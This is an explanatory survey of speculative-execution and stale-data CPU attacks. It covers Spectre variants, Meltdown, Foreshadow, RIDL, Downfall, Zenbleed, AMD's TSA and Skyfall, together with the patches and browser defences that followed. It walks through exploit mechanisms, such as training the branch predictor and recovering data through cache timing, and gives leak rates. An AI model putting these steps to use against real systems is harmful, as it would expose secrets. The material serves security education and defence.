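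1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of `x`, so that the direction predictor comes to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker gets `array1_size` and `array2` out of the cache, for example by reading a large amount of other data, and then calls the code with `x` = 4,000.
3. The processor needs `array1_size` for the comparison and has to wait for main memory. It predicts that the check will pass and continues.
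4. It reads position 4,000 of `array1`, which is address 5,000, and gets 65.
5. It multiplies 65 by 256 and requests position 16,640 of `array2`. If cache lines are 64 bytes long and `array2` starts at the beginning of one, this position is in line 260 of the array, and the processor loads that line.
6. The value of `array1_size` arrives. Since 4,000 is not less than 16, the processor discards the 65 and restores its registers, but line 260 stays in the cache.
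7. The attacker times a read at every multiple of 256 in `array2`. Only position 16,640 is fast, and 16,640 divided by 256 is 65.

The bounds check gave the correct answer, and by the manual's standard the program never read address 5,000. With a test program of this kind, Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second on a laptop. The attacker does not need access to `array2`, because Prime+Probe can reveal which cache line the victim loaded. The attacker can also time a second call to the same code with a valid `x`, which runs faster if it needs that line.

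The victim must contain code of this shape. Existing code that leaks a secret when the processor runs it speculatively with the wrong inputs is called a *gadget*. When Horn published, he had not found a usable variant 1 gadget in the Linux kernel, so he had the kernel create one. Linux lets users load small programs written in a restricted language called eBPF into the kernel, for example to filter network packets. The kernel verifies that each program is safe before running it. Horn's program passed because it was safe as long as the processor followed its bounds checks. When the processor ran it speculatively, it read kernel memory at around 2,000 bytes per second on an Intel server chip.

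Kocher and colleagues mounted a similar attack from JavaScript. Chrome's engine, V8, uses a *JIT compiler*, which turns a program into machine code while the program runs. It compiled their script correctly, with the bounds check in place, but the script still read private memory from the browser process. Language sandboxes are particularly exposed to variant 1 because an attacker inside one can write a gadget instead of having to search another process's code for one, and the sandbox's own compiler adds the check that the processor will mispredict.

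### Variant 2: steering another program's guess

Variant 2 lets the attacker choose which part of the victim's code the processor executes speculatively. It exploits the branch target buffer, where indirect branches from different programs can share an entry.

The attacker first finds a gadget anywhere in the victim's executable memory, including the standard libraries that most programs load. The attacker's own program then repeatedly runs a branch that the predictor cannot distinguish from one in the victim, jumping each time to the same address that the gadget has in the victim. The attacker's program can have anything at this address, because the predictor stores only the address. In Kocher and colleagues' tests, the predictor learned even from jumps to addresses that the attacker was not allowed to use.

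When the victim reaches its own branch and the true destination is not in the cache, the processor jumps to the gadget instead. The gadget reads a secret and loads a cache line whose address depends on it. A few hundred cycles later, the true destination arrives from memory and the processor abandons the gadget and continues there, but the line stays in the cache.

Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this on Windows with a small victim program that repeatedly combined a secret key with the beginning of a file, calculated a checksum, and paused. At each pause, two registers happened to contain data from the file, which the attacker could edit. In a library that all Windows programs use, they found two suitable consecutive instructions. The first takes the value at the memory address in one register and adds it to the other register, and the second reads memory at the resulting address. By choosing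 the contents of the file, they could read the victim's memory, although neither the program nor the library had a bug.

Such gadgets also undermine constant-time programming. A cryptographic function may follow all the constant-time rules and still return a secret number in a register. If the next branch speculatively jumps to an instruction that uses this register as an address, the secret determines which cache line the processor loads.

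Horn used variant 2 to read the memory of a host's kernel from inside a virtual machine on which he had administrator rights. He first had to work out by experiment how an Intel server chip predicts indirect branches. He found a general predictor that ignores the upper part of a branch's address and merges some of the remaining bits, so that many addresses share an entry. A second predictor, specialised for indirect calls, combines the last 12 bits of the address with a record of the 29 most recent taken branches, so the attacker has to imitate the jumps that the victim makes just before the targeted branch. The attack read around 1,500 bytes per second, after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a host with 64 gigabytes of memory. Horn had written it for one particular version of the host's kernel.

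### Returns, stores and a common classification

Researchers soon found that other predictors leaked in the same way. The return stack predicts correctly only if every return matches an earlier call. *PerSpectron* (2026) describes how an attacker can pollute it with a mismatched call and return, so that the processor continues at a gadget. *Speculative store bypass*, also known as variant 4, exploits data speculation. When a program overwrites a value and then reads it back, the processor may wrongly predict that the write and the read use different addresses, and read the old value. If the program was replacing an unsafe value, such as a pointer supplied by an attacker, the transient instructions still use the unsafe value.

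Canella and colleagues classified the growing list of attacks by what causes the transient instructions to run. In *Meltdown-type* attacks, these instructions run after an instruction that raises an exception, and in *Spectre-type* attacks, they run after a wrong prediction. A suffix in each attack's name identifies the permission check or predictor involved.

| Usual name | Classification | Why the transient instructions run |
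|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | Spectre-PHT (pattern history table, part of the direction predictor) | The processor mispredicts whether a conditional branch will jump |
| Variant 2 | Spectre-BTB (branch target buffer) | The processor mispredicts the destination of an indirect branch |
| SpectreRSB, ret2spec | Spectre-RSB (return stack buffer) | The processor mispredicts where a function will return |
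| Variant 4 | Spectre-STL (store to load) | The processor wrongly treats a read as independent of an earlier write |
| Variant 3, Meltdown | Meltdown-US (user/supervisor bit) | The exception for reading a kernel page takes effect late |

The two types also need different fixes. Kirzner and Morrison (2021), in *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, attribute Meltdown-type attacks to one manufacturer's implementation, which Intel could change in later chips. Every fast processor depends on prediction, however, so the manufacturers did not plan to remove Spectre completely in hardware and told programmers to restrict speculation in software.

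### Why Spectre is not an ordinary bug

Engineers usually fix a bug by finding the component that departs from its specification, but in slides for a May 2019 talk, Kocher and colleagues found no such component in Spectre. The branch predictor learns from past behaviour, as its designers intended. After a wrong guess, the processor restores the architectural state correctly. The transient reads fetch only data that the victim is allowed to read. Caches are allowed to keep what they load, and engineers had known for decades that caches leak information through timing.

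The slides compare Spectre to a *fault attack*, in which someone disturbs a chip's clock or power supply to cause a mistake while the chip runs a secure program. Programmers do not expect their code to be safe when the hardware executes it wrongly. A speculating processor makes such mistakes by itself many times a second, then corrects the official results.

Meltdown is more clearly a bug than Spectre, although both leave the architectural state correct. Lipp and colleagues write that no security problem arises at the architectural level. But in Meltdown the processor lets a program calculate with data it has no permission to read, and a designer can forbid that with a simple rule. No similar rule exists for Spectre, because the processor cannot determine which of the data that a program may read are secret, or from whom.

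Kocher and colleagues conclude that the specification is at fault. Manuals do not guarantee secrecy between processes, let alone between two parties in one process, so programmers have to guess what is safe. Testing helps them little, because some of the variant 2 tests for the original paper worked on Intel's Skylake chips but not on the older Haswell ones, and nobody can test code on future chips. The slides parody the advice that programmers received as a series of steps, the last of which is to blame the programmer. Programmers are told to add a barrier instruction wherever something could go wrong and nowhere else, because the barrier is very slow.

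Keeping transient instructions from changing the cache would not be enough to prevent leaks. Kocher and colleagues sketched attacks in which a transient multiplication delays a later one by an amount that depends on the secret, and others in which transient reads compete with other reads for access to memory. They had not built these attacks, but they expected that almost any observable effect of speculation could leak data.

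### The first patches

Programmers and manufacturers responded with four main defences, each aimed at a particular kind of wrong guess.

A *speculation barrier* is an instruction that stops the processor from running past it until all earlier branches are resolved. On Intel chips the instruction LFENCE had this effect, though the manual did not guarantee it. Intel agreed to add the guarantee after its engineers read a draft of the Spectre paper. A compiler could stop variant 1 by inserting a barrier after every conditional branch, but programs would lose most of the benefit of speculation. Using fewer barriers requires deciding which branches are dangerous. Protecting only passwords and encryption routines is not enough, because a gadget in any other part of the process can read their data. Barriers also don't protect old programs unless they are recompiled.

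*Index masking* slows the program less. Before reading an array, the program forces the index into the valid range with an arithmetic operation, which the processor carries out without guessing. For an array with 16 entries, the operation keeps only the last four binary digits of the index. The attacker's index of 4,000 then becomes 0, even in transient execution. The Linux developers added such masks to eBPF. A mask matches the array's bounds exactly only if the array's size is a power of two. An array with ten entries needs the mask for 16, so the programmer must ensure that the next six positions hold nothing secret. More importantly, masking protects only reads that a programmer or compiler has recognised as array accesses with an untrusted index.

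For variant 2, Google's engineers devised the *retpoline*, which replaces an indirect branch with a return instruction. The program first makes a call, which places the address of a harmless endless loop on the processor's return stack. It then overwrites the real return address in memory with the intended destination and returns. The processor predicts a return into the loop and stays there until it has read the true destination, so it does not use the attacker's entry in the branch target buffer. Kirzner and Morrison say that retpolines effectively switch off the prediction of indirect calls, which makes each of these calls slower. Retpolines also rely on the processor predicting returns from the return stack alone, and they protect only code recompiled with them.

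The *Indirect Branch Prediction Barrier* (IBPB) is a command that erases the branch predictor's stored jump targets. Manufacturers added it through microcode updates. The operating system issues it when switching between two programs that should be isolated from each other, so that the second starts without the first one's training. The predictor then has to relearn its targets, so frequent use slows programs down. This makes IBPB of little use between a sandboxed program and the rest of its process, which take turns far more often than the operating system switches between processes. Because IBPB acts only at the moment of the switch, it also cannot separate two programs that run on the same core at the same time through simultaneous multithreading.

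Kocher and colleagues warned from the start that such measures were a stopgap until manufacturers changed their designs. Manufacturers later built defences into the predictors, but researchers have found ways past several of those too.

### Type confusion: gadgets without a bounds check

Because the best-known example of variant 1 is a bounds check, compilers and kernel developers mainly looked for bounds checks. Kirzner and Morrison showed that this search misses a large group of gadgets that rely on *speculative type confusion*, in which the processor guesses wrong and runs code with a variable that holds the wrong kind of value, such as an attacker-chosen number in place of a trusted pointer.

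A compiler can create such a gadget from harmless source code. Suppose a function receives a command, a pointer and a number *x*, and an attacker controls only *x*. If the command is A, the function does some work with *x*. If the command is B, it reads memory at the pointer. No command is both A and B, so the compiler may reuse the pointer's register for *x* during the work for A. But the processor may predict that both conditions are true and run the code for A followed by the code for B, which then reads memory at the address *x*. The function has no array index to mask, and neither condition depends on *x*, so a programmer who reads the source code sees no reason to add a barrier. Another version of the compiler might not produce the gadget.

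Kirzner and Morrison used eBPF to demonstrate the danger. By then Linux masked the array accesses in eBPF programs, and its safety check examined every path that a program could take in correct execution. But the check skipped combinations of branches that contradict each other. On a fully patched machine, an ordinary user could load a program with such a combination and read any part of physical memory at 6.7 kilobytes per second, with 99 percent accuracy. This was more than three times as fast as Horn's attack on the unpatched kernel. Administrators could bar ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, but Linux did not do so by default.

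The two researchers also searched the rest of the Linux kernel. They found several gadgets that compilers had introduced, and dozens of places that were safe only by chance. In some of these, the attacker controls a 32-bit value, which is too short for a kernel address on a 64-bit machine. If a later version of Linux made the variable longer, the code would become exploitable, and nobody would have reason to connect the change with Spectre.

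Many of the near misses came from an attempt to recover the speed lost to retpolines. For frequent indirect calls, the kernel's developers had written conditional branches that compare the destination with a few likely functions and call the matching one directly. This avoids variant 2, but the processor can also mispredict these branches and speculatively run a function meant for one kind of object on another kind.

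Some defences cover every form of variant 1. One is *speculative load hardening*, in which the compiler adds code that tracks whether the processor is on the correct path and makes memory reads on a wrong path harmless. It blocks the gadgets that Kirzner and Morrison found, but they put its overhead on kernel operations at up to 2.7 times. The lower-overhead modes in Microsoft's and Intel's compilers did not block these gadgets, and GCC, the compiler commonly used for Linux, required programmers to mark each sensitive variable by hand. Kirzner and Morrison doubted that this could work, because programmers cannot mark variables in gadgets that appear only in the compiler's output.

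Outside the kernel, many programming languages had no defence at all. Naseredini, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Analysis of Programming Languages and Their Execution Environments for Spectre Attacks*, examined 42 compilers and interpreters and found that 26 had no defence against any variant of Spectre. The other 16 included any compiler with even a single optional defence against one variant. Using a tool they had written, Naseredini and colleagues built working attacks in eight languages and against 11 compilers and interpreters not previously known to be affected. Some of the unprotected languages were used for security-critical software. A missing defence matters most when the language itself is the isolation boundary, but it also leaves gadgets in ordinary programs that attackers in other processes can use.

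### RISC-V: the same flaws on new chips

Most fast processors using RISC-V, an open instruction set, appeared after 2018, so their designers could have avoided these problems, but they adopted the same optimisations. *Software Mitigation of RISC-V Spectre Attacks* (2022) discussed demonstrations of variants 1 and 2 and of the return-stack attack on RISC-V cores, and proposed software defences for some of them. But most of this research concerned open academic designs, and many engineers thought the RISC-V chips on sale were too simple to be vulnerable.

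In August 2026 Lukas Gerlach and colleagues, from the German research centre CISPA and the Belgian university KU Leuven, disproved this in *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026). They tested all three out-of-order RISC-V processors on sale, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920, and found them all vulnerable. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), the attacks covered all four Spectre variants in the table above, and on the C910 the researchers read arbitrary Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. That is about a sixth of the rate Horn reached on an Intel chip in 2018, but fast enough to read a 256-bit encryption key in a tenth of a second once the attacker has located it.

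Gerlach and colleagues found that compilers, operating systems and applications for RISC-V had few of the defences that other processors had gained over eight years. Existing patches do not transfer easily, because RISC-V chips from different makers vary widely and software has no standard way to find out which weaknesses a chip has. The researchers searched the Linux kernel for gadgets and wrote patches, and the kernel's developers have accepted several of them. SC Media reports that SiFive and T-Head are working on the problem. SiFive, Nvidia and three other companies also support a proposal at RISC-V International, the organisation that maintains the instruction set, for an extension to protect against leaks through transient execution.

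RISC-V does not yet define an instruction that is guaranteed to stop speculation. Gerlach and colleagues therefore tested which existing instructions happen to stop it on the chips now on sale, and they offer these as a temporary substitute.

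## From August 2018: stale data in the processor's internal buffers

In August 2018, Foreshadow showed that data could still leak from the first-level cache after kernel page-table isolation (KPTI) had fixed Meltdown, which earlier that year had seemed like a single mistake that new chips would avoid. Researchers have since found similar leaks in smaller and less familiar parts of the processor. In most of them, a read cannot finish normally, so the processor passes on *stale data* left over from an earlier operation, and other instructions use it before the processor corrects the mistake.

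### Foreshadow: reading from a page marked absent

Each entry in a page table contains a physical address and several flags. One flag, the present bit, indicates whether the page is in memory. When the operating system moves a page to disk, it clears this bit. If a program then tries to access the page, the processor should raise an exception and ignore the address in the entry.

Before Intel's chips raised the exception, they looked up the address in the core's first-level cache and, if the data was there, passed it to transient instructions. Intel calls this flaw *L1 Terminal Fault* (L1TF) because the missing page ends address translation early. Jo Van Bulck and colleagues described in *Foreshadow* (2018) how to use it to attack SGX, an Intel feature that keeps a region of memory secret even from the operating system. While investigating their report, Intel found that the flaw also let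 attackers read data across the boundaries around kernels and virtual machines.

An ordinary program cannot edit its page table, so it can use only the addresses that the kernel happens to leave in absent entries. A guest's kernel, however, writes the first layer of its own page tables:

1. The guest's kernel creates an entry with a physical address of its choice and clears the present bit.
2. It reads from that page. The processor finds the page absent and stops translating, so it never consults the second layer of page tables, which confines the guest. It treats the address in the entry as a real physical address on the host.
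3. If the first-level cache holds data from that address, the processor passes it to transient instructions, and the guest recovers it by timing, as in Meltdown.

The guest can therefore read whatever the host or another guest has left in the cache. This cache held only 32 kilobytes on most Intel chips of the time, but an attacker can make the hypervisor load more data by repeatedly requesting services from it. Full virtual machines had withstood Meltdown, and KPTI doesn't help here because the attacker controls the page table. SC Media reports that researchers were still able to leak data from Google's and Amazon's clouds with L1TF in 2025.

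Linux protects against the version of the attack that ordinary programs can use by inverting the address bits in absent page-table entries, so that the entries point to memory the machine does not have. This adds almost no overhead, but the host cannot make a malicious guest do it.

### RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout: attacks without an address

A core also keeps data in several small buffers. *Line fill buffers* hold cache lines on their way into the first-level cache, *load ports* handle values that the core is reading, and the *store buffer* holds writes that have not yet reached the cache. Programs that take turns on a core use the same buffers. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), the two threads also share the fill buffers and load ports while both are running.

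In May 2019 several research groups published attacks that read these buffers. Intel calls these attacks *Microarchitectural Data Sampling* (MDS). The attacker's program starts a read that the processor cannot complete normally, for example because it will cause an exception. Before the processor reissues the read, it may pass on a value that another program's read left in a buffer. *ZombieLoad* (Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, 2019) exploited the fill buffers in this way to obtain data from programs on the same thread and on the core's other thread.

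Meltdown and Foreshadow let the attacker choose which address to read, whereas the fill-buffer attacks leak whatever data passes through the buffers. Hiding or unmapping an address therefore no longer protects the data stored there, but most of the leaked data is useless to the attacker, who needs a way to recognise the interesting part.

Stephan van Schaik and colleagues did this in *RIDL* (2019) by matching text they already knew. In the Linux password file, the administrator's line begins with "root:". Their program repeatedly ran a command that made the system read this file, and collected short runs of bytes from the buffers. It kept only the runs that began with the known text, read the next byte from them, and added that byte to the text to match. Recovering the hash of the administrator's password (a scrambled form that an attacker can test guesses against) took about 24 hours.

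Fallout targets the store buffer and gives the attacker a little more control. To decide quickly whether a read needs a value from a recent write, the processor may compare only the last 12 bits of the two addresses, which give the position within a 4-kilobyte page. If these bits match and the attacker's read fails, the processor can give that read a value the kernel has just written to the same position in a different page. The attacker can therefore choose the position within a page, but not which page the value comes from. The researchers found that Intel's Coffee Lake R chips, which had new protection against Meltdown, were more vulnerable to Fallout than older chips.

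### Flushing, clearing and keeping strangers off the core

Operating systems and hypervisors responded with four main defences. Two remove data when the processor switches between parties, and two restrict what may run on a core at the same time.

| Defence | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Flushing the first-level cache | The hypervisor empties the cache before it enters a guest | Nothing refills the cache with secrets while the guest runs |
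| Clearing buffers | The kernel or hypervisor overwrites the buffers before it runs less trusted code | The manufacturer has identified every buffer that leaks |
| Turning SMT off | Each core runs one program at a time | Data does not leak between cores |
| Core scheduling | Only programs that trust each other share a core | The operator has grouped them correctly, and the kernel handles nothing secret beside them |

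Cache flushing became practical when an Intel microcode update added a command that empties only the first-level cache instead of every level. Even so, Linux by default skips the flush when the host has run only code that Linux developers consider unlikely to have touched secrets.

To clear the buffers, Intel reused VERW, an old and rarely used instruction that checks whether a program may write to a segment of memory. After a microcode update, VERW also overwrites the fill buffers, load ports and store buffer. The kernel runs VERW just before returning to an ordinary program, and the hypervisor runs it before entering a guest.

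Neither kind of cleaning protects against a program on the core's other thread, which can read new data as soon as it arrives. The simplest remedy is to turn SMT off. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, did so by default on Intel chips in June 2018, and Google did the same in ChromeOS after the May 2019 attacks. Server owners were more reluctant because they would lose the extra work the second thread does.

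*Core scheduling*, which Linux gained in 2021, keeps some of this benefit. The administrator gives the same label to programs that don't need protection from each other, and the kernel runs two programs on a core at the same time only if their labels match. If no matching program is ready, the second thread stays idle. A cloud company can give each customer's virtual machine its own label, so customers never share a core at the same time. But if one thread enters the kernel to handle an interrupt, the program on the other thread may keep running and sample the kernel's data. Core scheduling also doesn't remove the data that programs leave behind when they take turns on a core, so it has to be combined with flushing and clearing.

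Researchers soon found cases where the assumptions behind these defences failed. Intel had designed its Cascade Lake server chips to resist the attacks of May 2019. In November 2019 Schwarz and colleagues showed that these chips still leaked data from their fill buffers when a TSX transaction was interrupted at the right moment. Owners had to switch TSX off or install microcode that made VERW clear the buffers on these chips too. In 2020 *CrossTalk*, by Hany Ragab and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, described a buffer that all the cores of some Intel chips share. An attacker on another core could use this buffer to read the output of the chip's random number generator, which programs use to create encryption keys. Turning SMT off does not prevent this, and Intel had to change the microcode again.

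Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, blame such failures on the way manufacturers develop and check patches. Some leaks are fixed in hardware, some in microcode and some in the operating system, and manufacturers leave others open because they consider them minor and expensive to close. To check a patch, engineers usually confirm that the published attack no longer works or reason about the design on paper. Neither method is likely to reveal a leak from a buffer that nobody has thought of.

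### Downfall and Zenbleed

In August 2023 Daniel Moghimi of Google disclosed such a buffer. Modern processors have wide *vector registers*, which hold several numbers at once. Intel's *gather* instruction fills one with values from scattered memory addresses. To do this quickly, the core uses an internal buffer that is shared by both threads and also used for other vector operations. In the *Downfall* attack, a transient gather passes on stale data from this buffer, and the attacker recovers it through the cache. Programs use vector registers for encryption and for copying ordinary data, so many kinds of secrets pass through the buffer.

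Downfall crossed the boundaries between processes, between a program and the kernel, and between virtual machines. It worked on Intel chips from Skylake to Ice Lake and Tiger Lake, although Intel had built the last two to resist earlier data leaks. Existing software defences also failed, because VERW did not clear the gather buffer. Moghimi sampled data from OpenSSL while it ran on the other thread of the same core. In runs of about ten seconds, he recovered all of 100 different 128-bit AES keys and 86 of 100 256-bit keys. A 128-bit key is 16 bytes long, so the useful leak rate was under two bytes per second. The attack collected much more data but discarded most of it. Intel's microcode fix stops the gather instruction from passing on data early, which can slow programs by up to half if they use the instruction heavily.

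*Zenbleed*, which Tavis Ormandy of Google had published two weeks earlier, affects AMD's Zen 2 chips and does not need a side channel. The core stores the contents of vector registers in a common pool, the *register file*, and assigns space in it as programs need it. When a program clears the upper half of a vector register, the processor only marks that half as zero and releases its space. If the processor cleared the register on a wrong guess, it undoes this by removing the mark, but by then the space may hold another program's data, which now appears in the attacker's register.

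The attacker can read the register directly because its official contents are wrong. Unlike Spectre, Zenbleed is an ordinary bug in the sense that the processor leaves the architectural state in a condition that its manual does not allow. All programs on a core, including those in different virtual machines, share a register file, and common text-handling functions put passwords and other strings in vector registers. Ormandy measured a leak rate of "about 30 kb per core, per second". Even if "kb" means kilobits, that is more than a hundred 256-bit keys per second. AMD corrected the fault with microcode, and owners still waiting for the update could set a control bit that avoided the fault but somewhat slowed the processor.

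Older designs can also contain undiscovered leaks. In 2026 AMD disclosed that programs on its first Zen chips, which date from 2017, could obtain stale data from the circuit that divides floating-point numbers. Researchers at CISPA had found the flaw, according to the Xen hypervisor project. AMD rated the flaw's severity at 2.0 out of 10, because the circuit handles limited data and privileged code rarely uses it. The operating system can prevent the leak by setting a control bit, whether or not SMT is on.

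### Transient Scheduler Attacks: a leak that leaves the cache unchanged

Oleksenko and colleagues, from Microsoft, ETH Zurich and a Max Planck institute, found another group of leaks with an automated testing tool and reported them to the manufacturers in June 2024. AMD disclosed them on 8 July 2025 as *Transient Scheduler Attacks* (TSA). AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) attributes them to *false completion*, in which the processor predicts that a read will finish quickly and starts the instructions that depend on it before detecting that the read has failed.

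The guidance described two variants:

- *TSA-L1* leaks from the first-level cache. A line from a given address can be in one of several places there. To avoid searching them all, the processor compares a short digest of the address, called a *microtag*, with the microtags of the stored lines. Two addresses can have the same microtag, so the processor may select the wrong line and pass on its contents.
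- *TSA-SQ* leaks from the store queue, which holds writes in progress. A read may match a write whose value is not yet available. The processor can then pass on the value of an older write that previously occupied the same place in the queue.

After a false completion, the processor repeats the read and the instructions that depend on it with the correct value. It also prevents reads and writes that depend on the invalid value from changing the cache, so the usual method of timing 256 cache lines does not work. But the invalid value can affect how long other instructions take, and the attacker measures that instead. Kocher and colleagues had warned in 2018 that hiding transient changes to the cache would not be enough.

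AMD concluded that TSA-L1 could leak data across every common boundary: from the kernel to a program, from a hypervisor to a guest, between programs and between guests. It considered TSA-SQ a realistic threat only from the kernel to a program, because the store queue is small and the processor makes many other writes during switches across the other boundaries, which take longer. An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine and usually has to trigger the victim many times. AMD did not believe that a malicious website could exploit either variant.

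Turning SMT off would not stop these attacks. The two threads of a core do not share microtags, and one thread can see the other's old writes only after the other becomes idle. AMD's fix was again to clear the stale data with VERW, which new microcode made possible on AMD chips. The kernel has to run VERW when returning to a program, the hypervisor when entering a guest, and both before the processor goes idle. AMD warned that other commands for flushing caches might not work against TSA-L1. According to Xen's *x86: Transitive Scheduler Attacks* (2025), manufacturers had included the microcode in firmware updates from about December 2024, seven months before the disclosure, but it had no effect until the hypervisor and operating systems used VERW at the right points.

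The researchers also found two ways to infer the contents of certain control registers. The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) lists both with a severity score of 3.8 out of 10. According to Xen's advisory, no fix is planned because these registers do not normally contain anything sensitive.

### The correction for Zen 5

In its July 2025 guidance, AMD said that the Zen 3 and Zen 4 generations were vulnerable and that existing Zen 5 chips were not. The Xen project repeated in its advisory that only those two generations were believed to be affected. Operators of Zen 5 servers therefore had no reason to turn on the new clearing.

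In November 2026 AMD corrected this. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) quotes AMD as now saying that Zen 5 processors are "impacted differently" from earlier ones. Both known variants affect them, and so does a third flaw, CVE-2026-0004, which Xen calls *TSA-Fill*. Like TSA-L1, it may let a program infer data in the first-level cache. AMD had left its public assurance uncorrected for 16 months, although the microcode for Zen 5 had been available in Linux's firmware collection since 23 September. AMD describes all three flaws as difficult to exploit, and neither AMD nor Google reported any attacks.

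Google offers virtual machines on *Turin*, AMD's line of Zen 5 server processors. By the time of its announcement, Google had protected guests from each other and the host from its guests. But data could still leak between the kernel and processes inside a guest, and only the guest's own kernel can clear stale data when it switches between them. A customer who runs untrusted programs as separate processes or containers in one virtual machine depends on this isolation inside the guest.

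Customers had to install a patched operating system and then stop their virtual machine completely and start it again, because "Rebooting the guest OS isn't enough", as Google told them. According to AMD's guidance from 2025, a guest's kernel relies on the hypervisor to report what the processor can do, including whether VERW clears the stale data. Google was updating this report, but a virtual machine receives the new version only when it is stopped and started. After a reboot, a patched kernel may still get the old report and leave the clearing off.

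The fix therefore required new microcode from AMD, a change by Google, a patch from the guest operating system's supplier, and action by the customer. As of 12 November, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the third flaw only in its development branch. Google offered no temporary measure for customers whose supplier had no patch yet, and no way to tell when the updated processor information had reached their machine.

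### Skyfall: TSA against encrypted virtual machines

AMD's *SEV-SNP* protects a virtual machine from the company that hosts it by encrypting the guest's memory and restricting the hypervisor's access. In its 2025 guidance, AMD recognised that a malicious hypervisor might use TSA against such a guest, and said the new microcode would prevent this automatically. In November 2026 a team from ETH Zurich and Google disproved that claim with *SKYFALL*.

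Earlier TSA attacks used microtags that the processor had computed from the virtual addresses that programs use. The team found that some privileged operations, which access memory by physical address, also leave data in the cache with microtags. An attacker can choose a virtual address with the same microtag as one of these physical addresses and sample the data with TSA.

The attacker also needs the processor to leave the data uncleared. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the hypervisor can cause this by deliberately making a guest fail to start. When the start fails, the processor has already loaded part of the guest's saved state into the cache, and it skips the usual clearing. The researchers recovered the contents of a guest's registers, including a disk-encryption key. For this test they had modified the guest's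 kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but a real attacker could use an existing technique to step through the guest until the key appears.

The same method exposed decrypted microcode and memory reserved for the machine's firmware. AMD listed a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the corresponding firmware in November.

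## From 2018: browsers stop relying on one shared process

Clearing caches and buffers helps when the processor switches between processes or virtual machines, but it doesn't protect code from other code in the same process. In January 2018, the Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari browsers each used several processes, but they put pages from different websites into the same one and relied on the JavaScript engine to keep the sites apart. Variant 1 of Spectre broke this separation because a script could make the processor run past the engine's safety checks. Google's V8 team tried to restore the separation in software but later gave up.

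### The universal read gadget

Mcilroy and colleagues base their argument on their model of architectural and hidden state. They show that a program in this model can store a bit in the hidden state, erase the bit from its registers and memory, and still recover it with a clock, much as the observer in the 256-line example recovered a byte.

Speculative execution lets an attacker choose which bits go into this store. Mcilroy and colleagues used it to build what they call a *universal read gadget*, a procedure that takes an address and a bit position and returns that bit of the process's memory. The procedure is fully valid in its programming language. They concluded that an attacker could write one in most languages that provide a clock, on most processors then in use.

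Speculative type confusion gives an attacker many more opportunities than array bounds checks do. In one example, objects of class A keep a pointer in the field where objects of class B keep an integer. After many calls with objects of class A, the processor speculatively runs A's code on a B object and uses the attacker's integer as an address. Switch statements, the main loop of an interpreter and functions that accept a varying number of arguments can lead to similar mistakes.

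The team wrote working attacks in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly. In C++, using the processor's cycle counter, they read over 1 kilobyte per second with 99.99 percent accuracy. In JavaScript, with only a coarse clock, they read over 10 bytes per second. At that rate, a script that knows where a 128-bit key is stored can read it in less than two seconds.

### What the V8 team built and measured

The team added several defences to V8 and measured them with Octane, a set of JavaScript test programs.

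| Defence | What it is meant to stop | Effect on Octane's running time |
|---|---|---|
| A speculation barrier at every branch | Variant 1 | 2.8 times as long |
| Retpolines for every indirect jump | Variant 2 | 1.52 times as long |
| Masks on array indexes | Variant 1 through array reads | 10 percent longer |
| Poisoning | Variant 1 in general, including type confusion | 19 percent longer |

*Poisoning* is a form of the speculative load hardening that other compilers offer. The compiler reserves one register, which holds 1 while the processor is on the correct path. After each branch, the program recomputes the branch's condition with ordinary arithmetic and sets the register to 0 if the processor has taken the wrong path. The program multiplies the address of every read by this register, so on a wrong path it can read only address 0, where nothing secret is stored. Mcilroy and colleagues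 sketched a proof that, in their model, a program with this defence never speculatively reads an address that it would not also read in correct execution.

The proof covers only variant 1, and only while the protective code stays in the program. The extra arithmetic has no effect in correct execution, so an optimiser may remove it as unnecessary. A V8 engineer added an optimisation that accidentally removed the defences. Variant 2 can also bypass the defences by sending the processor to a point just after the check.

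Nothing the team tried stopped Variant 4, in which the processor reads an old value because it has not detected a recent write. V8's compiler keeps temporary values in slots on the stack and reuses each slot for values of different types. If the processor reads a slot too early, it may get a number the attacker chose instead of a pointer. Preventing this for stack slots alone would have meant redesigning the last stage of the compiler, which the team thought might take years, with no guarantee of success. The browser's millions of lines of C++ would also have needed protection. Intel and AMD offered a setting that prevents this kind of speculation, but it was off by default, and a browser usually cannot change such settings itself.

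Chrome shipped some of the defences in versions 64 to 67. Mcilroy and colleagues nevertheless concluded that on the processors of the time, no language could keep data secret between parties that share an address space. For clocks, they supported this with a general argument about optimisation. For variant 4, their evidence was that an experienced team had looked for a practical software defence and found none. This is weaker than a proof of impossibility, but it was enough to decide what Chrome should do.

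### What remains of security by language

Andy Wingo, a compiler programmer, had reached a similar view in a 2018 blog essay, *spectre and the end of langsec*. *Langsec*, short for language security, uses a language's exact definition to prove things about programs, such as that an untrusted component can never obtain a certain secret. Google's Caja compiler used this approach to separate components of a single web page. Such proofs assume that the machine does what the language's definition specifies and nothing else that matters, and Spectre showed that this assumption is false.

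Wingo was just as troubled by the fixes. Nobody had proved that retpolines and masks work; engineers had "simply observed" that they were effective on current hardware. He thought compilers could try to force the chip to behave exactly as specified, or language designers could include caches and predictors in their language definitions, which might push manufacturers to disclose more about them. Leakage contracts such as the one in *Granite* take the second approach.

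Mark Miller, who had worked on Caja, replied that this was "hardly the end of langsec". Caja's developers had never made strong promises about secrecy, because they had no formal basis for ruling out side channels. Their promises about *integrity*, meaning that one component cannot change another's data, were unaffected. The V8 team's analysis supports Miller on this point, since transient instructions can reveal memory but cannot alter the architectural state. A safe language therefore still protects a process that contains no secrets. The distinction matters less when the process does contain secrets, because an attacker who steals a password can log in and change the victim's data.

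### Coarser clocks

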